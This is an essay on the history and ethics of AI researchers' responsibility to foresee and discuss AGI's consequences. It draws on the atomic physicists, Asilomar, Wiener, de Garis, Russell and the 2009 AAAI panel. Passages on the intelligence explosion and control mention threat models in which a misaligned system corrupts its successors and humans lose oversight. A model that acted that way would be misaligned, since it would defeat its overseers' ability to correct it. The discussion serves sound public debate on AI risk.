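# The Debate over the Social Consequences of Artificial General Intelligence and the Responsibility of AI Researchers to Anticipate Them

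## What AI researchers are asked to anticipate, and where the demand came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Since the 1950s, some of the researchers who hope to build one have argued that they must think about the consequences, and discuss them publicly, before they succeed. Colleagues have replied that such talk is premature, that it serves the interests of the people doing it, that anyone who believes it should stop doing the research, or that the decision belongs to someone else. The debate is older than the term AGI and draws heavily on two earlier episodes, one in nuclear physics and one in molecular biology, in which scientists saw a danger in their own work and tried to address it.

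### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed." Later definitions use different standards. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and propose comparing a machine on each one with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Surveys of experts have more often focused on jobs. Their usual test, which appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is whether a machine could do the work of most occupations at least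 as well as an ordinary person.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to mixing up how many kinds of task a machine can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but does little else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The distinction matters when arguing about consequences, because mass unemployment would require a machine that does most jobs adequately, while most scenarios about losing control require one that is better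 than its overseers.

Researchers in this debate still use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The word has recently become ambiguous, because a presidential order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in all cases, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*.

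An intelligence explosion is the supposed process that would lead from AGI to superintelligence, in which machines design better machines, each step faster than the last. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could match a baby's at many times the expense, and the baby Newton's for a little more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Three years after that essay, he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

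Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put numbers on the idea. They mean an acceleration that squeezes years of progress in AI into months or less. The version they examine runs on software alone. AI systems do more of the research, the research yields better systems, and the better systems amount to a larger and faster workforce for the next round. Whether this loop speeds up or peters out depends on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort:

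- If *r* < 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* = 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* > 1, progress accelerates for as long as the condition holds.

Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after machines had taken over all the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half without other obstacles. Progress could be slower because experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues concede that the evidence on these points is mixed, indirect or missing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided on whether an explosion is possible at all.

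### The consequences in dispute

The main long-term consequences debated are loss of human control over the machines, mass unemployment, concentration of power, and war. In a few pages from 1962, Good already expected efficient robots to cause unemployment and saw a danger that rival machines would come into conflict. His remedy was a single machine under United Nations control. By the standards of the present debate, that remedy is itself alarming because no one could match the power of whoever directed the machine.

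Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power, whether between states or inside a company, fail once one party can vastly outwit the rest. A government that automates its key functions also needs the cooperation of fewer people to stay in power. A state that expects a rival's modest lead to become decisive has a reason to start a war first. As people do less of the research, they lose the skill and the opportunities to catch faults, and a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could corrupt its successors. Chan and colleagues say less about jobs, mainly that the disruption would arrive sooner and leave less time to adapt. They call all these effects uncertain. For example, machines might excel at mathematics or hacking long before they excel at everything, which would give society some time to respond.

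### Three duties and two kinds of responsibility

People who want researchers to "take responsibility" for such outcomes may be asking for any of three things. The first is a duty to anticipate, which means thinking seriously about where the work may lead. The second is a duty to discuss, which means also telling the public and governments what the researcher foresees and taking part in the debate. The third is a duty to refrain from certain research altogether.

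An argument against one of these duties may not count against the others. If nobody can forecast the effects of AGI, the duty to anticipate them is hard to defend, but a researcher might still refrain out of caution. The duties can also conflict. A researcher who warns the public that a weapon is possible also informs the people he or she fears.

Responsibility also has two senses. Backward-looking responsibility concerns whether somebody contributed to a harm, whether she could have known, and whether she should now take the blame or compensate for it. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what somebody can still prevent. People have it because of their knowledge or position, even if they have done nothing wrong. A doctor on an aeroplane has it when another passenger collapses. A retired chemist whose published result others have used to make a poison may be in the reverse position, answerable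 for the harm but no longer able to prevent it. Before a technology is built, most of the responsibility that critics assign to researchers is forward-looking.

A researcher who foresees a serious harm from her project, tells only her employer, and keeps working has met the duty to anticipate but not the duty to discuss, because she has not told the public or any government. She has still done more than a colleague who told no one. Whether she has broken a duty to refrain depends on whether her project is one that nobody should pursue, and the fact that she foresaw a serious harm is not enough to settle that.

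If the harm comes about, her memo shifts part of the blame to the managers who read it and did nothing, but it also proves that she knew about the danger. The memo could help prevent the harm only as far as her employer was willing to act on it. If the managers shelved it, the danger remained, and she could still have done something about it by telling others or leaving. Her best defence is that she could do more good inside than outside, but that depends on the facts of her workplace and may be false.

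### The atomic physicists

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard started thinking about chain reactions in 1933, patented his ideas, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late."

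When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his plan to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that a splitting nucleus releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's circle then cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments. To protect everyone's claim to priority, physicists would still send their papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Joliot refused.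 He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared that a rival's publication would lose him the funding for his work on nuclear power. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years off, and because of a mistaken news report they believed the secret was already out in America. Their next paper, in April 1939, led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

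Secrecy came a year late. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940, and that summer, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to vet American papers on fission, without government involvement. Meanwhile, Fermi angrily gave in to pressure to withhold his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. German scientists got the figure wrong, abandoned carbon, and tried to build reactors with a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

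The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has studied Szilard's case for lessons. The summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015) is more skeptical of Szilard's impact than Weart's account is. According to the summary, his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because Germany lagged far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard also did not always favor silence. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible.

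By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and a government committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), this conclusion prompted the next protest. Seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a reply within days. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that scientists in the past "could disclaim direct responsibility" for how others used their discoveries, but no longer could. Apart from any question of blame, they also saw reason to speak because they knew of a grave danger of which "the rest of mankind is unaware." They wanted the bomb demonstrated to the United Nations on a desert or barren island, and warned that without an international agreement an arms race would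 begin at once, though other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The United States bombed Hiroshima that August, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Franck Report comes close to the case of the researcher who tells only her employer. It was secret, with six numbered copies, and the Espionage Act forbade showing it to outsiders. Franck and his colleagues did not propose to stop the work, and one of their arguments for delay was that the United States could use the time to build up a stockpile. Because their employer was a government, telling it met half of the duty to discuss, whereas an engineer at a private AI company who tells only her managers has met neither half. But their position shared a weakness with hers, because no outside reader could object when military censors inked out sentences in every copy.

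Ten years later, Russell and Einstein (1955) and nine other signatories appealed to everyone in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, and urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes. They wrote that the best authorities thought hydrogen bombs could end the human race, without claiming that this was certain, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy." One signatory, Joliot, had refused to keep the secret in 1939. So people who invoke "the example of the physicists" can mean hiding results, briefing a government in confidence, or warning the whole world, and they do not always say which.

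### Asilomar

Molecular biologists went further than the physicists by pausing some of their research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different sources. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists these as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

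About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers, officials and reporters. They had little data, but decided that recombinant DNA research should resume under rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives two principles behind those rules, that containment should be planned into the experiment from the start and that its strength should match the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

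Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, judged the meeting a success because the public trusted scientists who had raised the alarm against their own interest, and restrictive national legislation was never passed. After hundreds of millions of experiments, nobody had documented a hazard to public health. According to Berg, the prevailing view is that the people who had seen no risk from the start were right, and he did not credit the precautions for the safety record. Asilomar therefore shows that a research community can halt its own work, and that it may do so over a danger that turns out not to exist.

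Asilomar has another limit as a model for thinking about AGI. The participants left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, and critics have faulted them for this ever since. Berg replied that such matters were far in the future, and that scientists would deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable." Those who want AI researchers to anticipate long-term social consequences are asking for what the Asilomar participants deliberately put off. Berg also doubted that the method would work for other issues. It worked at Asilomar because the issue was new and the scientists settled it before an entrenched opposition had formed, and he expected it to fail wherever economic self-interest and clashing values were already involved. AI certainly involves large sums of money. Chan and colleagues estimate that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share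 of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

### The AI debate in outline

From the 1950s to the 1990s, warnings about AI came mostly from individuals, among them the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, and later the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Professional panels took up the subject between 2008 and 2015. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened one in 2008, which met the next year at Asilomar. Horvitz and Selman (2009) admit in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site partly for its symbolism. Open letters followed from 2015 to 2025, beginning with a request for more safety research and ending with a call to prohibit superintelligence. In 2026 the argument moved into elections and legislatures. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump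 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord on AI on 29 September, the same day as the order.

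## The case that researchers must discuss the consequences before they succeed

Norbert Wiener, Hugo de Garis and Stuart Russell, all scientists in or close to AI, have each defended parts of the case for an early public warning. None of them set it out as a single argument. Assembled from their work and that of their allies, it runs as follows:

1. AI researchers know before other people what machines will soon be able to do.
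2. Their work helps to bring those machines about.
3. The harm could be very large and impossible to undo.
4. Laws, treaties and public institutions take a long time to adapt.
5. The people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to the risk.
6. Therefore researchers must raise the matter early and in public.

The duty falls on researchers in particular because they understand the work and contribute to its effects. The possible harm is too large for them to keep the usual silence about unfinished work. They should speak early because institutions respond slowly, and in public because the people affected have not consented and could not object to a confidential memorandum sent to a minister. Someone who rejected only the premise about consent could conclude that researchers should brief the government in secret, as Franck's committee did in 1945.

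### Wiener on machines that outrun their critics

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had tried early to reach the general public. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a New York Times editor asked him in 1949 for an article on the coming machine age, rejected two drafts and proposed merging them, which Wiener declined to do. In a 1950 passage quoted in *The history of digital ethics* (2025), he worried less about machines acting by themselves than about "a human being or a block of human beings" using them to control everybody else.

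In December 1959 he raised a different worry in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the lecture became his *Science* article of May 1960. Computers were spreading through industry. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

Wiener wanted his audience to give up the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. It chose moves by giving numerical weights to such things as the number and mobility of the pieces. Between games it reviewed its record, calculated which weights would have fitted the games it won, and used them in later games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had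 programmed it.

Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out how it was doing it, and then human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant." He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. In the same way, an off switch does not help an operator who lacks the information to know when to press it.

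Two of Wiener's examples involve machines that do exactly what their owners asked. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months before. A machine trained on war games, since a country could not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it, wins on points but destroys the nation. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

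At the end of the article, Wiener turned to scientists. A person is slower than a computer but faster than the development of science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. Wiener thought this second mismatch caused the same kind of trouble as the first. An individual scientist can contemplate only "a very limited sector" of the process he is part of, and can only partly check whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener agreed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that people always do best by applying new powers as fast as they can. Despite scientists' limited view, he wanted them to "exert the full strength of our imagination" on where those powers might lead.

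Wiener argued that scientists have a duty to anticipate consequences. He did not explicitly say that they must tell the public what they foresee, although he plainly acted as if they must. His argument is also awkward support for the premise that researchers know first, since he describes a scientist who has to look ahead because he sees so little.

### The programmer's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in," as Pessimists Archive quotes him. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, according to the excerpts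 in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is to believe in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel had a point about some of Wiener's language, which drew on Samuel Butler's Victorian prophecy that machines would come to dominate mankind. His argument was much weaker against Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where the machine followed only its owner's instructions and still ruined him. The danger lies in subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can specify the goal and the rules and still fail to see what follows from them. Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about the facts of the checkers program.

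If a machine's intentions always belong to its programmer, as Samuel argued, then so does the blame. He held this view for decades. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings" and judged that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. But anyone who thinks the failings are human has, if anything, more reason to want programmers to think about the consequences of their work.

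Samuel's better argument was that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine imitates, so people would stay on top even when machines designed other machines. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that he granted one apparent exception. Some researchers were building networks that imitated neurons and strengthened their own connections when they succeeded, which in theory could produce something able to act independently of people. Samuel thought building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

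Today's leading AI systems belong to the family Samuel set aside. They are artificial neural networks, which copy the brain only loosely but adjust their own connections in training, and the engineers who train them often cannot tell why they give a particular answer. Samuel's reassurance depended on his belief that researchers would need this understanding before they could build capable systems, but they have built them without it.

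### De Garis and the example of the physicists

Nearly thirty years after this exchange, Hugo de Garis took up the argument in the American AI association's magazine, *AI Magazine* (*Vol. 10 No. 2*, 1989). In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) used the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect far above the human level. He predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate the politics of the next century, and he pleaded for a world conference on it.

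De Garis (1990) set out the moral reasoning more clearly in the philosophy article that followed, *The 21st. Century Artilect*. He compared AI researchers with nuclear physicists just after the discovery of fission, very few of whom "thought hard about the consequences to humanity" of life in a nuclear age. Some AI researchers, he wrote, feared that if their field "simply rushes ahead" without considering the long-term political, social and philosophical consequences, humanity might end up in a predicament as bad as the threat of nuclear war. He described this concern as growing among researchers around the world, but cited only himself and one other author as evidence.

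His history is about half right. Few physicists thought hard about a bomb in early 1939, but Szilard did, and the colleagues who failed to keep the secret, including Joliot, had mostly heard his argument for keeping it. So the episode is poor evidence that thinking about the consequences in time would have averted them, and it may show only that agreeing on what to do is harder than foreseeing the consequences.

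The comparison is weaker still as support for public debate. In 1939 Szilard sought secrecy, because open discussion of chain reactions would have helped Germany, whereas De Garis wanted a world conference. De Garis could correctly reply that AI in 1989 had no single finding, like the neutron measurements, that would enable a rival to build the weapon. But AI researchers therefore also lacked the kind of evidence that made Szilard's alarm reasonable. A physicist could count the neutrons released by each fission and learn whether a chain reaction was possible, while De Garis had a trend in computer hardware and a conviction that neuroscience would supply the rest.

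He noted that an atomic bomb, unlike such a machine, has the enormous advantage of being "totally stupid," so people remain in control of it. He thought a machine able to modify itself by trial and error could lose whatever sympathy for humans its builders had given it, and that people would not be intelligent enough to foresee the change. If he was right, AI researchers bear more responsibility than the physicists did. They also had more time, one or two human generations by his estimate, compared with the six and a half years between the news of fission and Hiroshima.

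Rather than expecting engineers to settle the matter, de Garis called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy to decide whether people should allow artilects at all, and whether any ban should last forever. He took seriously the possibility that a ban should not be permanent, because creating a higher form of intelligence might be a moral duty. Years later, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he mentioned trying to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on the subject. In *The Artilect War*, he complained that philosophers remained largely unaware of the issue while the technologists were "creating the problem."

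He was one of those technologists throughout. In the 1990s he led the Brain Builder Group at a research laboratory in Kyoto. There he planned an artificial brain of 10,000 modules to control a robot kitten, according to the Krasnow Institute's announcement of one of his seminars. By 2001 he was in Brussels, working on what he called the world's first artificial brain. In 2008 he started a four-year project at Xiamen University, with a budget of three million yuan, to build another from 15,000 evolved neural networks.

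De Garis acknowledged the tension, calling himself "part of the problem". He said that if he were wholeheartedly in favour of artilects, he would keep quiet and get on with the work. He raised the alarm so that humanity could stop the development if it chose to. Yet he also thought that work on artificial brains was too useful to stop for another thirty years or so, and that economic and military pressure to continue would probably make artilects inevitable. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because if nobody will be able to stop in thirty years, warning people without asking anyone to stop now gives humanity no real choice. He fulfilled a duty to discuss the consequences, but the purpose of that discussion is unclear.

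Some people who shared de Garis's interest in the subject thought he was doing harm. Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in the email thread *Re: Hugo de Garis* that de Garis was exaggerating, and might be making the conflict he feared more likely by caricaturing the two sides in advance. Sandberg still credited him with trying to think ahead, and wished for reasoned debate.

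### Russell's question

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arrived at a milder question for the leading figures in AI: "What if you succeed?" He writes in *Human Compatible* that David Lodge's comic novel *Small World* inspired it. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent rivals what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. The field of AI had always aimed to build machines of human or greater ability, but had given little or no thought to what would happen if it did.

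The last section of Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" It mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. Russell recalled in *Defining Intelligence* that the picture had looked fairly balanced in 1994. He changed his mind slowly, and by 2013 he was convinced that the issue might be the most important one facing humanity.

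That year Russell put the question directly to his profession in a panel at one of the main AI conferences. In *The Future of AI*, he told the audience that success would matter more than anything people had ever done, and that it might also be the last thing they did. He then asked what the best and worst cases were, whether researchers could affect which one came about, and what they should do now. The panellists included a former president of the AI association, the developer of Google's driverless car, and Sandberg. In November he presented a version of this to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. He said there would be pandemonium if an alien civilisation sent notice that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, but the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent machines had been underwhelming.

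The question is a good one because it is conditional. It does not depend on dates or probabilities, or on any premise that an ambitious AI researcher has not already accepted. A person who seeks funding to build a thinking machine cannot easily say that the machine is too far-fetched to discuss. The question has less force for someone who never had that ambition and works on, say, translation or reading X-rays. Russell knew that people enter the field for different reasons, and his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* list a better understanding of human intelligence as one of them.

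Russell later did more than ask about the consequences of success. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Dewey (2016) declared it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial." Discussion alone cannot ensure that, and their paper sets out a programme of technical research. Researchers probably could not ensure it by any means, because so much depends on governments and buyers. By the time of *Human Compatible*, Russell thought the field had built on a mistake, and the NZ Herald reported that he was preparing a new edition of his textbook with Norvig to admit that they "got it all wrong." He was still raising the question of success in 2022. His essay *If We Succeed*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), briefly covers cybercrime, surveillance, bias and autonomous weapons before turning to the consequences of success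 itself.

The textbook suggests that a duty to discuss the consequences may achieve little. Millions of students at more than 1,000 universities have trained with it, according to the NZ Herald. The question appeared at the end of the book from the first edition, yet even the man who put it there remained unpersuaded for eighteen years.

### Objections to the premises

All five premises are open to challenge. Russell has written that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, a remark quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). But his remark covers only the premise about harm, and only for machines that are both superintelligent and badly designed.

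The claim that researchers know first looks doubtful as history. Butler, a novelist, worried about machines taking over in the 1860s, while Samuel, who knew more about machine learning than almost anyone else in 1960, dismissed the danger. Russell admits that by 2010 the people who had begun to consider that superhuman AI might turn out badly were mostly outsiders. But researchers do have earlier knowledge of a narrower kind. A novelist can imagine a bomb, but in March 1939 only a handful of people knew how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The premise holds for this kind of knowledge, but it then supports a smaller duty. On this reading, researchers owe the public a prompt and honest account of what their machines can do and how fast that is changing, but their opinions about the future of work or war carry no special weight.

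A researcher can object to the claim about causal contribution by saying that her own share is tiny, that others will decide how to use the result, and that somebody else would do the same work if she didn't. This last point, the replaceability argument, has some force against a duty to refrain from the work but almost none against a duty to discuss its consequences, because if the technology will arrive whatever she does, other people need the warning even more. The objection does raise the question of what causal contribution adds, since a journalist who knew the same facts would seem to have a duty to report them too. Most people would say that contributing makes the duty stricter. A passer-by who sees a gas leak should mention it, but the plumber working on the pipe has much less excuse for saying nothing.

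The size of the possible harm also matters. Almost any research could conceivably end in disaster, and if that were enough to require a warning, scientists would issue so many that nobody would listen. The possible benefits are also very large, and fear could delay them. Szilard recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said perhaps ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. How likely a harm must be before it creates a duty depends on how much the duty demands. Giving up a career over a one per cent risk is a great deal to ask, but giving a public lecture takes little effort. Public talk can also do harm, as Sandberg's complaint about de Garis suggests, but seldom on the scale of the harm at issue.

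Slow institutions are a reason to speak early only if someone can say what "early" means. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *The far out future of AI* (1987) that human-level machines might be anywhere from five to five hundred years away. With a range that wide, a warning may come so soon that the public forgets it or prepares for the wrong machine. Supporters of early discussion can reply that warning too late is worse, because an early warning can be repeated and a late one is useless. Franck and his colleagues wrote their warning only two months before Hiroshima. De Garis thought that even twenty to fifty years would probably be too short to create a world government able to enforce a ban. The low end of McCarthy's range, five years, is less time than many treaties take. But people who have heard the same warning for decades may discount it when it is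 finally true.

Taken literally, the premise about consent would let one affected person's refusal stop any invention, and nobody asked the public to agree to the car or the telephone. In a democracy, people usually consent to risks through the governments they elect. But voters can't instruct a government about a risk they have never heard of, so they need to be told. Defenders of the duty need only claim that those who bear the risk should know about it and have a chance to object while objecting can still make a difference. De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The result was usually somewhere between 60/40 for and 60/40 against. People who attend such a lecture are not a representative sample of the public, and they had just spent an hour with de Garis, but such divided votes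 still give researchers reason not to assume that everyone else would agree.

### Recklessness and negligence

Even if all five premises are true, they imply a duty only when combined with a moral rule. Some have sought this rule in a special code for the profession. *The history of digital ethics* recounts that in 1968 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker demanded that scientists take a Hippocratic oath. He expected computers to transform life within decades and feared for people's freedom from "anonymous powers." The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that no special code is necessary, because the rule binds everybody.

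Ordinary morality holds people responsible for some harms they never intended. A person is reckless if she knowingly puts others at unreasonable risk, as a driver does by racing through a village. She is negligent if she doesn't know of the risk but would have known had she taken reasonable care, for example by watching the road. Douglas asks why scientists should be exempt. They might claim that knowledge is valuable enough to override other concerns, but few people believe that about experiments on human beings. They might prefer to leave the consequences to someone else, but that person would need the authority to watch over their research and intervene in it, because only someone close to the work can see the risks as they arise. Most scientists value their autonomy too much to accept such a supervisor, so Douglas concludes that they must carry the responsibility themselves.

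Douglas's argument avoids an objection to Wiener's, that it demands unlimited foresight. She holds scientists responsible only for what others in their position could reasonably have foreseen. An AI researcher who has never considered where her work may lead is open to a charge of negligence, but one who has considered it carefully and found no serious danger is not, even if she turns out to be wrong.

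De Garis is a harder case. He was not negligent, since he believed that his line of work might end in a war that killed billions, but continuing with it sounds reckless. His defence would be that artificial brains would do great good for thirty years and that the dangerous decisions would come later, so the risk of his own experiments was reasonable. That may have been true of an experiment like a robot kitten. But his warnings do not help his defence, because someone who warns others of a risk can still be reckless in creating it.

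For the same reason, Douglas's rule supports a duty to anticipate more directly than a duty to discuss. A researcher can avoid negligence by thinking about the consequences of her work, and recklessness by making the work safer or stopping it. She has to speak publicly only when she cannot reduce the risk alone, or when other people are entitled to a say in whether to take it. Defenders of a duty to discuss believe that AGI meets both conditions. Their opponents, however, can appeal to the standard of reasonable foresight. If most competent researchers consider human-level machines too distant to reason about, a researcher who ignores such machines is taking as much care as her colleagues, and it would be hard to fault her under Douglas's test without faulting the whole field.

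## The case that long-term speculation is premature

Respected scientists were among the AI researchers who ignored human-level machines in the 2000s. In 2009 a panel of leading AI scientists reviewed public fears of runaway machines and judged them unlikely to come true. Some of them continued to argue for years that it was too early to worry.

Those who consider long-term speculation premature argue that AGI is a long way off, and that the people alarmed about it mostly work outside AI and take their picture of it from films and novels. They also argue that talk of catastrophe feeds hype and may lead governments to restrict useful research, and that AI raises problems researchers can do something about today. Some of these beliefs may be true even if others are false. How soon a danger will arrive, for example, does not settle whether researchers should work on it now, because a distant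 danger may need decades of preparation and there may be nothing useful they can do about a close one.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the study as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, counting the chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of AI alarm, also took part, but Russell and de Garis did not. After several months of email and telephone calls, most of the participants met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

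One subgroup, which dealt with the pace of AI and fears about control, reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to write rules for autonomous machines, some in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. That August, Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence), and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup thought that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. Its members still saw value in research on checking how complex systems will behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

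The subgroup also advised AI scientists to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes," to explain why scientists felt comfortable, and to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. The subgroup thus accepted that scientists have a duty to discuss long-term consequences, but wanted them to be reassuring. Calling radical outcomes unlikely also goes further than calling speculation premature, because if it is too early to say anything useful about superintelligence, no one can yet say that disaster is unlikely. Horvitz and Selman's interim report does not explain why the scientists felt comfortable, although it mentions that many of them found the field's progress disappointingly slow.

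A second subgroup, on shorter-term challenges, discussed privacy, smooth handovers between machines and people, and systems that can explain their reasoning. It also considered how criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims for a long time before attacking. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel wanted research on defences before any evidence of the crime appeared. So its members did not object to anticipating a danger nobody had yet seen. Malware was different because they could name the work that would help, such as cryptography and intrusion detection.

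The third subgroup, on ethical and legal issues, asked who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful decision that nobody foresaw, such as one about medical treatment or weapons targeting. Its members also asked how people are affected by dealing with machines that appear to care about them.

The chairs had picked Asilomar partly for its associations, but they stressed that their situation was very different from that of 1975. The molecular biologists had met during a moratorium, under pressure because they had suddenly become able to modify genes. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress." Some panellists felt that the urgency came from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman cited *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil with a forthcoming film, as an example.

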